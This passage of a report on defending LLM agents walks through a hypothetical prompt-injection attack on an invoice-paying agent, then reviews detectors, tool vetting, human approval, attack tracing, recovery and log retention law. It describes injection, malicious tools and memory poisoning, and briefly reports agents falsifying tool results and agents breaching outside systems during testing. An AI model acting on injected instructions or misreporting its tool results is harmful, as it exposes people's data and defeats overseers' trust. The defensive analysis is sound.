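CaMeL and FIDES both need people to write policies. Sequeira and colleagues instead let Agent-Sentry learn an agent's normal behaviour from earlier runs. It uses the record of where each argument came from, and examines each proposed action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments with past runs. It allows the action, blocks it or leaves the case open.
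2. For open cases, a fixed check allows the action if its sensitive values are on an approved list and come from trusted sources.
3. If that does not settle the matter, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request. It sees only a limited excerpt of any untrusted text.

In the attacked run, the classifier would probably block the call or leave it undecided, because the recipient's address came from an unusual source. If the call was left undecided, the address would fail the second check, and the judge would have to decide whether paying a bill requires sending the details of 4,000 bank accounts to a stranger.

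On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. For the invoice company, this would mean interrupting about ten legitimate invoices a day and missing about one effective attack in 18. Sequeira and colleagues report slightly better results on their own larger benchmark, where Agent-Sentry blocked over 96% of attacks. But users in that benchmark more often state the sensitive values in their requests, which makes an unfamiliar value easier to recognise. The lower figures are a better guide for the invoice company because its agent gets the amounts from strangers' emails.

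The researchers also say that Agent-Sentry adds less delay than CaMeL or FIDES. This is plausible because Agent-Sentry calls an extra model only for cases that the first two stages do not resolve.

### ToolGuardian: checking the tools themselves

CaMeL, FIDES and its later version, Prudentia, all rely on tools doing only what they are supposed to do. If the send_mail tool secretly copied each message, the labels on a call to it would still look normal. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses this gap by checking each tool before installation and during use.

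Before a tool is installed, ToolGuardian collects up to four kinds of evidence about it: its description, the requests it makes to the operating system, what it does in a trial run, and its source code. ToolGuardian turns this evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool can connect to the network", and applies written rules to them. One rule rejects any tool that can both run system commands and use the network. During a task, ToolGuardian applies further rules to check whether each call suits the task and whether a sequence of calls is dangerous, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.

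Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian on 16 tools, eight of which they had altered to do harm while keeping their original descriptions. Using everything except the source code, it classified 88% of the tools correctly. Its F1 score for rejecting tools, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.86. Together, these figures imply that it admitted two of the eight malicious tools and rejected no harmless ones. When it also used the source code, it detected more risky behaviour but rejected more harmless tools.

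It also judged all 20 test scenarios for tool use correctly, but so did a set of hand-written checks and a language model that received the same facts. The scenarios were therefore too easy to show which method is best. They test decisions about tool calls, not whether an agent can finish its work under the rules.

The four systems faced different tests, so the table below does not rank them.

| System | Test and model | Attacks that got through | Legitimate work | Cost |
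|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | No tasks completed under attack | 212 seconds a task, against 53.5 undefended |
| CaMeL | *CapLite*'s tests, small models | 20 of 13,935 | About 29% of tasks completed under attack | 93,700 tokens a run, against 28,000 undefended |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None, against 152 undefended | 41% to 59% of tasks completed without an attack | 1.5 to 3.3 cents a task |
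| Agent-Sentry | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 5.7% of otherwise successful injections | About 95% of harmless runs allowed | An extra model call in undecided cases |
| ToolGuardian | 16 tools and 20 scenarios | Two of eight malicious tools | All 20 decisions on tool use correct | Rule checks before installation and at each call |

### Asking a person

Many products ask the user before the agent does anything important. GitHub Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, can read on its own but needs approval for other tool calls. If the invoice company required approval for every payment and every email, someone would have to answer 400 requests a day, which would take more than two hours at 20 seconds each. With one attack a month, about one request in 12,000 would be harmful, and a clerk is unlikely to keep reading carefully through that many requests.

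Researchers call this approval or confirmation fatigue and agree that it is a problem, but there is little evidence from agents. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2016 article on security fatigue and a 2011 study of alerts in medical software, both older than today's agents. Pirch and colleagues point to similar experience with permission requests on mobile phones. These comparisons make fatigue likely, but they do not show how many of an agent's harmful requests people would approve. Choi and colleagues examined the approval requests of existing products and found that even an attentive user may lack the information to decide.

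Kolluri and colleagues measured how many requests to the user an agent could avoid. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and also tells the model which policies apply, so that it can plan around them. When Prudentia has to open an untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text once. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the user checks the email and the agent does all ten without asking for approval each time. The table gives their results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, with requests totaled over all the tasks each agent completed.

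| Agent | Requests to a person | Tasks completed without any request | Tasks completed with unlimited requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Without human help, Prudentia completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with a person answering every request. This advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and made three times as many requests. The study counted requests but didn't test how well people answer them, because it assumed they would approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones.

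*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a person only about cases that rules cannot settle. It sorts data flows into four groups: those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it permits without asking, and those it refers to a person. For the invoice agent, the software would block any message that combines several suppliers' rows, require a confirmation after each payment, permit that confirmation without asking, and consult the head of accounts before the agent writes to an address that is not on file.

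### Fixed limits or flexible judgement

Doshi and colleagues want fixed limits to come first, even if agents become less useful. They argue that a detector only lowers an attack's chance of success, and a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers defeated a dozen such probabilistic defences. Fixed limits also prevent accidents. In one of Doshi and colleagues' examples, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with a medical appointment, and names the treatment in its email to coworkers. A filter for malicious instructions would miss this because nobody attacked the agent, but a label marking the appointment as private would stop the email. Doshi and colleagues checked a mathematical model of the scheme but did not test it on a running agent.

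Critics argue that people use agents because nobody can list the steps in advance. Sequeira and colleagues call CaMeL expensive and rigid, and say that fixed policies and labels adapt poorly to new agents and tools. Their best evidence is that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also finds that most defences cannot support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads. It adds that handing these cases to people may not solve the problem, since it is unclear how willing and able users are to step in.

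Both sides have good evidence, but it concerns different kinds of work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the sequence of steps depends on the data. The sequence depends on the data in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. A fixed plan therefore makes an agent only slightly less useful for office and travel tasks, but much less useful for banking and Slack. Better models have narrowed the gap on AgentDojo, as Prudentia's results with GPT-5 show, but nobody has yet shown the same on more open-ended tasks.

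A wrong fixed limit also leaves an invoice unpaid only until somebody notices and corrects the rule, whereas a wrong flexible judgement may expose 4,000 bank accounts to a stranger. For an agent that does the same job 200 times a day, fixed limits on payments and outgoing mail are clearly the better first choice. Monitoring can then be used to find problems that the labels allow, such as a real supplier charging twice the usual price. A general assistant has to act on whatever its user's emails request, so limits strict enough to be safe would rule out much of its work. Its owner can still put fixed limits on the few actions that nobody can undo, but has to rely on detectors and approval for the rest.

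## How is an attack traced back and its effects undone?

An investigation usually starts from one suspicious event. At the invoice company, this is the third tool call of the attacked run, in which the agent mailed 4,000 supplier rows to an outside address. An investigator works backward through the trace and finds that the recipient's address came from read_mail and the message's contents came from query_suppliers.

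The next step back is harder because the agent called query_suppliers without a supplier number, so there is no argument to trace. The planted text affected the query only through the model's decision to make it, and a record of where data came from doesn't include that decision. The investigator has to look for it in the model's recorded reasoning, or infer it from the invoice, which contains a request for the whole table.

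The order of events doesn't show which event caused another. The agent created a legitimate payment right after it mailed the table, but the theft did not cause the payment. An investigator who linked every call to the one before it would wrongly count the payment as part of the attack. Rerunning the agent without the invoice would remove both the theft and the payment, which would show that the invoice mattered but not which sentence in it led to the theft. A better test is to remove only the suspicious sentence and repeat the run several times, because the model's choices are partly random.

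### AgentTracer

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, describe a system that links tool calls by the purpose they serve. They call a goal, together with the tool calls that carry it out, a task intent. The user intent is the sequence of calls that the user's request requires. An injected instruction adds a second intent, and the log then mixes the two:

⟨u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …⟩

Each u serves the user and each a serves the attacker. AgentTracer tries to pick out the attacker's calls and find the text that started them:

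1. Someone identifies a suspicious call. AgentTracer finds it in the log, keeps only the part between that call and the user request before it, and drops any calls that failed.
2. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning. For each decision, it extracts what prompted the decision, the intended action and the expected result. AgentTracer matches these with the calls that the agent really made.
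3. AgentTracer builds a dependency graph. Its points are the user's request and the items the agent read or created, such as emails and files, and its links are tool calls.
4. It works out what the user authorised. It splits the request into steps and adds the supporting actions that such steps normally need, such as finding a file before sending it.
5. It checks the action, target and conditions of every link against this authorisation, and marks the links that don't fit.
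6. Starting from the suspicious call, it follows the marked links backward until there are no more. If the path begins at an item from outside, AgentTracer reports that item as the source of the injection. Otherwise the agent may simply have misunderstood its task.

The invoice agent's standing order authorises paying bills and sending confirmations to suppliers. An invoice may supply details such as the amount, but not new tasks. The agent mails the table to the wrong recipient, and its query covers 4,000 rows when the task needs one. The marked path should therefore lead from the sent message to the table, and from the table to the invoice. It ends at the invoice because the standing order authorised reading the mail.

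#### The test and its limits

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs, containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls, mainly to see whether AgentTracer still worked amid unrelated activity. It found the exact log line where the planted text entered the context in 94.2% of 600 attacks. On average, it recovered 90.2% of the attacker's calls, and 93.6% of the calls it listed belonged to the attack.

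The researchers used another 100 attacks to compare AgentTracer with five earlier tracing methods and with two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, that read the logs directly.

| Method | Correct entry point | Attacker's calls recovered | Listed calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80.3% | 66.8% |
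| Codex | 70% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88.3% | 75.4% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48.0% | 91.4% |

AgentArmor recovered more of the attacks, but nearly half of the calls it listed were harmless. Some earlier methods had no complete public code, so the researchers rebuilt them from published descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

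A further experiment on 100 attacks used a graph that simply linked each call to the next in time order. With this graph, AgentTracer's accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of the attacker's calls it recovered fell from 90.3% to 58.5%.

The main test was less difficult than its 9,000 background calls suggest, because AgentTracer started with the suspicious call identified and used it to discard almost all of the log in the first step. When a language model read the full history instead, accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, although the analysis used 51% more tokens. In practice, the hard part may be noticing the suspicious call.

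AgentTracer also needs the agent's reasoning, which a company that rents its model may not receive. It looks for instructions in ordinary language, so it might miss false data that leads an agent to pay the wrong account while apparently doing its job. On 100 logs without attacks, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links, or 3.5%. The researchers did not run the backward search on those logs, so they did not measure how often AgentTracer would attribute a harmless action to an injection.

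### The response, step by step

The agent should not keep working while someone investigates. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends writing and testing procedures in advance to detect, contain and recover from an agent's compromise, but doesn't set out the steps. Dehghantanha lists most of the necessary measures. At the invoice company, the response could go as follows:

1. **Pause the agent.** Staff stop new runs, freeze payments and emails that are still waiting, and block traffic to the attacker's address.
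2. **Preserve the records.** They copy the trace, the planted email, the agent's memory and the tool descriptions before anyone starts cleaning up.
3. **Revoke credentials.** They cancel the agent's certificate, its access to the four tools and any permissions it passed to sub-agents.
4. **Find every affected system.** The trace leads to the supplier database, the mail server and the payment system. Staff also search other runs for the same sender, address and wording, and check what the agent saved to memory or passed to other agents.
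5. **Reverse the changes.** They work through the affected systems one at a time and check each result.
6. **Notify the owners.** They tell the suppliers whose bank details left the company, and the operators of any outside systems the agent changed.

The order can change with the case. Dehghantanha includes revoking credentials in isolating the agent, before preserving evidence. This order is better when an intruder has stolen a credential, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because pausing one agent doesn't stop someone else from using its credential. In the invoice attack, nobody stole the credential, so staff can take a few minutes to copy the records first. They should notify the suppliers before finishing the fifth step, since a thief could already be using the account details.

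The planted email must also be removed from the agent's mailbox before the agent restarts, or the attack could happen again. Dehghantanha recommends turning each incident into a test that the repaired agent has to pass.

#### Automating the response

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates part of this work. A person writes a rule that names a tool, describes an incident in plain language and explains how to repair the damage. After each call to that tool, the agent checks whether the incident has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the repair, ends its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

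In tests on three kinds of agent running GPT-5, AIR detected over 90% of incidents and repaired over 90% of those where repair was possible. Repairs took 11 to 26 seconds on average. But the researchers wrote AIR's rules from the benchmarks' own lists of risks, so the rules roughly matched the incidents being tested. For agents that write and run code, the researchers considered 18 of the 25 kinds of incident irreversible and did not score repairs for them. One of these was posting sensitive files online, the closest match to the stolen supplier table. AIR detected all 25 such cases, but only after the files were public.

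AIR has another weakness as a response to injection. It relies on the agent to judge and repair its own actions, even though the agent has just followed an attacker's instructions. At the invoice company, separate software should pause the agent, and a person should direct the repairs.

### What can be reversed

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The person or agent making the repair must already have permission to write it back, without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The paper also sorts actions into five classes, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

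| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing | Reading one supplier's row |
| R1 | The company can restore the earlier state | A draft payment that nobody outside has seen |
| R2 | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | A scheduled payment that the bank will cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or an outside process, or has no clear limit on effort | A completed payment that another bank would have to return |
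| R4 | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | The mailed supplier table |

The company can undo a draft payment by deleting it. But if it deletes the stolen table from the sent-mail folder, the attacker still has the table and the company loses evidence.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a middle case of "compensatable" actions, such as sending a mistaken message that a second message can cancel. If the agent told a supplier the wrong payment date, a second email can correct it, but it can't undo the disclosure of 4,000 bank accounts to a stranger.

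A company can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If the mail server held every message from the agent for ten minutes, an alarm during that time could still stop the stolen table from going out. Suppliers would hardly notice the delay in their confirmations.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched. The three conditions are more useful than the ratings because a company can check its own systems against them.

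#### Undoing damage without destroying later work

Restoring an old copy of the data can erase legitimate changes made since that copy. Suppose a compromised agent changes one supplier's bank account number on Monday, and staff add ten new suppliers on Tuesday. If the company restores Sunday's copy of the supplier table on Wednesday, it removes the false account number but also the ten new suppliers.

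Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on files. In all eight cases where someone had edited a file after the agent, restoring the original copy erased the later work. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the method left the decision to a person.

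The researchers found a similar remedy for databases, which restores a field's old value only if the field still contains what the agent wrote. In a small test, this reversed the agent's changes without affecting later edits to other rows, and it left alone any row that someone had changed since the agent did. The experiments did not cover people writing to the database during the repair, which could easily happen in a busy accounts department.

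### Finding and removing poisoned memory

If an attack left something in the agent's memory, the damage may appear weeks later. In the earlier example, an email in March led the invoice agent to save a false note that a supplier had changed banks, and in April the agent paid the wrong account. An investigator starts from the April payment and finds the note in the agent's context. The note's record should lead to the March run that saved it and the email that prompted it.

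Yao and colleagues tried this kind of cross-session search on 45 cases and found the entry point in more than 85% of them. They left the result out of their formal evaluation because the sample was too small.

Next, the investigator has to trace the email forward to everything derived from it, such as a monthly summary or the purchasing agent's copy. A text search for the false account number would miss a summary that only says the supplier has a new bank. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore treats blocking an event, repairing an entry, and repairing anything derived from that entry as different outcomes.

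Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent had learned new skills from harmful old ones, and its performance had dropped. Removing only the original harmful skills recovered little of the loss, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, though still not all. A false fact can spread through summaries in much the same way.

#### Five requirements for repairable memory

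Lin and colleagues propose five "governance primitives", which are requirements for a memory system. Their survey defines these requirements but doesn't test a system that meets all five. The last column lists the related work the survey describes.

| Primitive | What it requires | Use against the false note | What others have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Every entry has a verified source with permission to write it | A stranger's email can't create a note about bank details | Mathematical models of related designs |
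| Provenance visibility | An auditor can follow each entry back to its original sources | Staff find the email and the summaries that used it | Tracing poisoned text in fixed document collections |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries that the requester may see | Agents without permission can't retrieve the note | Separating users' memories, with synthetic users |
| Rollbackability | The system can restore an earlier state under current rules | Staff return to the memory from before the email | Restoring snapshots of a whole memory |
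| Verified forgetting | Tests show that deleted content rarely comes back | Staff check that no answer reveals the false account | Searching for leftovers and testing later sessions |

The tests in the last column cover separate parts in different systems, so they don't show that the parts would work together. Write authorisation also cannot stop a supplier with permission to update its own details from supplying a false account number, so the company would have to check the number by other means.

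Rollback needs particular care, because it can bring back deleted information, such as the note about the freelancer Keller's illness. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

Here Mₜ is the current memory, Mₜ₀ is the memory at the earlier time t₀, and L is the part the agent can use. Pₜ applies current deletions and access rules. The restored memory must therefore match the old one except for anything the company has since deleted or restricted.

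Even a correct rollback loses the useful notes the agent wrote after t₀. Selective repair keeps them by removing only the false note and whatever depends on it. According to Lin and colleagues, one such method improved the agent's recovery right after a repair and lowered the cost, but some faults came back later. For the invoice agent, selective repair is the better choice if the records of each note's sources are complete. If they aren't, rollback is safer even though it loses a month of notes, because selective repair could miss a summary that could redirect another payment.

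Few researchers have worked on such repairs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature and classed only two as recovery and 14 as corrective. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in agent memory and finds that undoing effects outside the memory is even rarer. Even after the invoice company removes the false note and everything derived from it, the company still has to ask the bank to recover April's payment.

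## How long should agent records be kept, and what do the rules require?

An investigator can find out why April's payment went to the wrong bank account only if the company still has the records from March, when the agent saved the false note. Keeping every trace for years would be best for investigations, but a full trace copies almost everything the agent read into a new store, and the longer the company keeps traces, the more a thief can take.

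### What a full log gives away

Each normal run at the hypothetical invoice company adds one supplier's row to the log, so within a few months the log would probably hold the bank details of most firms the company pays. That is nearly the same table the attacker tried to get with the planted invoice, and an intruder who got into the log could copy it without deceiving the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agentic systems attract attackers because they bring together users' prompts, company documents and the keys to other services. A full log holds all of this too, even after the agent has finished using it.

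Passwords are the easiest part of the problem. The coding assistant that NordLayer observed read a file of production passwords in ten sessions, so a full log of those sessions would contain at least ten copies. An investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not the password itself, so software can remove the password before writing the log entry. If a password still ends up in the log, the company can replace it, whereas the freelancer Keller's illness stays sensitive for as long as anyone has a copy of her email.

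The log also contains data about staff, including who approved each unusual payment, when, and how many seconds they took. A manager could use it to compare clerks' speed or read what they typed to the agent.

### What each safeguard costs an investigator

A company can make its log less dangerous in several ways, most of which also remove some evidence.

| Safeguard | In the invoice agent's log | Evidence lost |
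|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software blanks out account numbers and addresses before it writes the entry | The exact values, permanently |
| Pseudonyms | Software replaces each value with a code, always using the same code for the same value | Any resemblance between two values |
| Separate encrypted content | The trace holds only references to content in another store | None until someone destroys the key |
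| Tiered access | Engineers see timings, and only investigators can open the content | None, but the investigation may start later |
| Short retention | Software deletes entries after a fixed period | Everything about an attack that nobody noticed in time |

Redaction does less damage if the software leaves part of each value visible. An investigator who can see the last four digits of each account number could still notice that the agent paid a different account from the one on file. If those digits are roughly random, a false account would match by chance only about once in 10,000 cases. Free text is harder to redact. Most of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues broke down by type were paraphrases, and a program that looks for account numbers will not recognise a sentence about someone's illness.

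Pseudonyms preserve more evidence of the attack. The same code would replace the outside address in the result of read_mail and in the arguments of send_mail, so the investigator could see where the recipient came from without learning who it was. But an address that differs from a supplier's by one letter would get a completely different code, which would hide the imitation. The company would also need to keep the list or key that connects the codes to the original values, because someone would have to look up the address to block it at the mail server. Anyone who stole both the log and the list or key could recover the original values.

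Redaction and pseudonyms also prevent anyone from running a better detector over the full text a month later. A detector can read that text only during the run, before the software removes anything. OpenAI's review of old records might have missed the Medicare incident if the company had kept only the outcomes of the checks it knew about in June.

Encrypting the content separately is the best option for the invoice company because it keeps the evidence and limits what a thief gets from the trace alone. It can also make deletion easier. If each supplier's data has its own key, the company can destroy Keller's key to make every logged copy of her data unreadable. This works well for a normal run, which logs one supplier's row. In the attacked run, however, the database returned 4,000 rows in a single response. If the software encrypted that response under one key, erasing Keller's row would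 also erase the evidence about the other 3,999. The software therefore has to split the response by supplier before storing it.

Tiered access makes casual snooping harder, especially if opening the content requires two people and leaves a record. The company then needs to have two authorized people available, including at weekends. Tiered access doesn't reduce the amount of data, and an attacker who steals an administrator's account may be able to open every tier.

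### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only from AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise it in use.

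Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for an agent that sorts job applications, so it doesn't settle whether the agent's provider must log tool arguments or their sources. The Act instructs the Commission to publish guidelines on this article, which may give providers less choice about what to log.

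Two further articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that rents a finished agent may hold its own mail server's records while the supplier holds the model's inputs, so an investigation could depend on both. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use has both sets of duties.

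Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

#### The dates changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all three articles without changing their wording. They apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems in the high-risk fields listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products that fall under EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited delays with the technical standards and the national authorities.

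If a provider has lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. A recruitment agent that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years. It is unclear how this will work for agents, whose suppliers may replace the underlying model several times a year. A new model can change an agent's behaviour completely, so it ought to count as a significant change, but the Omnibus doesn't mention this case. The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

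#### Agents outside the duty

These rules don't cover most office agents. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the fields in Annex III. Paying suppliers, writing code and sorting email are not among them. The Act therefore doesn't require logging for the invoice agent, even though it can move money and read 4,000 bank accounts. The requirement could apply if the company let the agent decide which freelancers to keep, because the employment category also covers decisions about ending work contracts.

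Even within the listed fields, a system is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document this assessment before selling the system. The Omnibus clarifies that AI in a regulated product is not a safety component if it serves only convenience, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery has separate rules, which the Commission must align with the Act's logging requirements by August 2028. A person who runs an agent on a private mailbox outside any professional activity is not a deployer.

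The logging articles would probably not have helped with the breach of Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software and was not selling a high-risk system. The Act's requirements depend on what a system is for, but an agent with a harmless purpose can still do serious damage through its access.

The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office the main responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions. A new power that could matter to the large AI companies lets the Office order the operator of such a system to keep all the data the Office needs to check compliance. The Office generally has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty, ten times the minimum retention period for logs, so a company that deletes everything after six months could later be unable to defend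 itself.

### The GDPR's limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets no fixed retention period, so a company has to choose one and be able to justify it. Article 5 requires the company to limit personal data to what it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR protects people rather than firms, so it covers Keller's bank account and address but generally not the bank account of a limited company. Information about her illness gets extra protection because it is health data.

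The GDPR still applies to the log when pseudonyms replace names, because an entry remains Keller's personal data as long as the company can connect its code to her.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, Keller can ask the company to erase her data, and the company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if, for example, another law obliges it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim. A company with a high-risk agent might argue that the AI Act's six-month minimum is such a law. This argument is weak for the contents of her email, because Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act both make an exception for data protection law, and the Omnibus restates that the Act generally does not affect the GDPR. Article 12 of the Act also requires a record of events, such as the agent reading an email at a certain time, and the company can keep that entry after deleting the text. For the invoice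 agent, which has no six-month minimum, the company has to show that it still needs the text for security or another lawful reason.

The GDPR also gives companies a reason to keep records. After a personal data breach that may put people at risk, a company normally has 72 hours to notify the authority. Where possible, the notice must say roughly how many people are affected. If the risk is high, the company must also tell those people. If a log shows only that the database returned 4,000 rows to an agent, the company can use that number to estimate how many people are affected. But if the database holds more rows than that, the company can't tell from the log which people to notify.

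The law is stricter about using the log to watch staff. A company that collects records for security can't simply reuse them to rank its clerks, because the GDPR ties data to the purpose it was collected for. Software that does the ranking could also count as high-risk under the AI Act, whose employment category includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, an employer that uses a high-risk system at work must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

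Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require anyone to keep an agent's logs for six months, but the GDPR's limits on retention already apply. For now, a European company is more likely to break the law by keeping too many records than by keeping too few.

### What official bodies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six-agency guidance, applies to far more agents than the AI Act's logging duties do, but it isn't binding. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April as an information sheet, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it the next day as joint guidance. CISA can issue binding directives to US federal agencies, but this isn't one. According to the guidance's disclaimer, the material is general and not legal advice.

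The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using independent monitors, logs that agents can't write to, and human approval before anyone deletes log entries. They also want operators to watch an agent's inputs, outputs and internal processes, including its memory use, reasoning and decisions.

The agencies give no retention period. They recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information, but they don't discuss how much personal data the logs would contain. Their deletion rule also needs some adjustment for a company that has to delete old data regularly, because a person who had to approve each day's deletions would soon approve them without looking. The company could have a person approve the schedule once, let ordinary software carry it out, and hold every other deletion request for review. That would still stop an insider who asked an agent to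 "clean up" last week's logs.

Following the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would remove much of the problem, because an agent that never reads sensitive data can't copy it into a log. The invoice agent is too risky to fit that advice, but the AI Act's logging duties don't apply to it because it doesn't meet the law's definition of high-risk.

*AI Data Security*, which the NSA, CISA and partner agencies published in May 2025, covers the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. It recommends encryption, access controls, records of where data came from, and secure erasure of drives before reuse. It also recommends that an AI system's output generally have the same security classification as its input. By that standard, the invoice agent's log should have the same protection as the supplier table.

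In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry for information on how to secure agents. In February, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. One question in the paper is how to log an agent's actions verifiably and connect them to the person who authorised them. A concept paper is a set of questions and proposals, so companies can't yet treat it as a standard.

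#### An industry list

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list starts with attackers redirecting an agent's goals and also includes misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and poisoned memory. It is based on the judgement of the security specialists who contributed to it, not on measurements of how often each attack occurs. Companies can use it to check for types of attack they have overlooked, but it creates no legal duty and doesn't help them decide how long to keep logs.

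The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for planning defences, but warn that its 2025 list for language models, like a similar catalogue from the research organisation MITRE, may not fully cover attacks specific to agents. OWASP's agentic list, which the agencies include among their further resources, partly fills that gap.

#### Which advice has evidence behind it

The six agencies report no tests of their recommendations. They write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. Other research has tested some of the same ideas, though not in the form the agencies recommend.

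| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Monitor internal steps as well as outputs | Good. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark, checking only outputs missed about 60% of the runs that leaked |
| Compare independent monitors | Thin. AgentSight, which combines two views of a run, flagged the one attack in its test |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Indirect. METR found agents that had falsified tool results, but nobody has compared agents with and without such access |
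| Have a person approve log deletions | Indirect. Choi and colleagues found that existing approval requests often lack the information a person needs |

The two recommendations with only indirect evidence are still sensible, since denying an agent write access to its log takes almost no effort and the benefit doesn't depend on a detector's accuracy. Human approval is more doubtful, and will probably work only if approval requests are rare and show exactly which entries would be removed.

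### Choosing a period

Neither the law nor the official advice gives the invoice company a retention period, so it has to choose one based on how late an attack might be discovered. The public dates of the Medicare incident show how long that can take. OpenAI discovered the June breach only in August, when 30 days of logs would no longer have covered it. It told the Australian government 84 days after the breach. If the portal had kept its own logs for 90 days, the government would have had six days to save the relevant entries. Five of those days passed before Services Australia reported the matter to the national cybersecurity centre.

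This suggests that 90 days is too short. Discovery is also slower than the known cases suggest, because an attack discovered after the records are deleted may never be documented. Six months is about twice the delay in the Medicare case, and it matches the AI Act's minimum if the company ever gives the agent a high-risk task. A much longer period would be hard to justify under the GDPR for text that includes people's illnesses.

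The company could keep the encrypted content for six months and a reduced record for two years. The reduced record would contain times, tool names, row counts and the results of simple checks, such as whether the recipient's address matched the supplier's row. These fields take up little space, and most reveal nothing about individual suppliers. The company can store the names of staff who approved payments with the content and delete them after six months. When an alarm turns out to be real, an investigator should exempt the records of the affected runs from deletion until the case is closed.

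If someone discovered the attack on the invoice run after a year, the reduced record would still show that the agent had read 4,000 rows and then written to an address that did not belong to any supplier. The company could warn its suppliers, but it could no longer tell from the log who had received their bank details.
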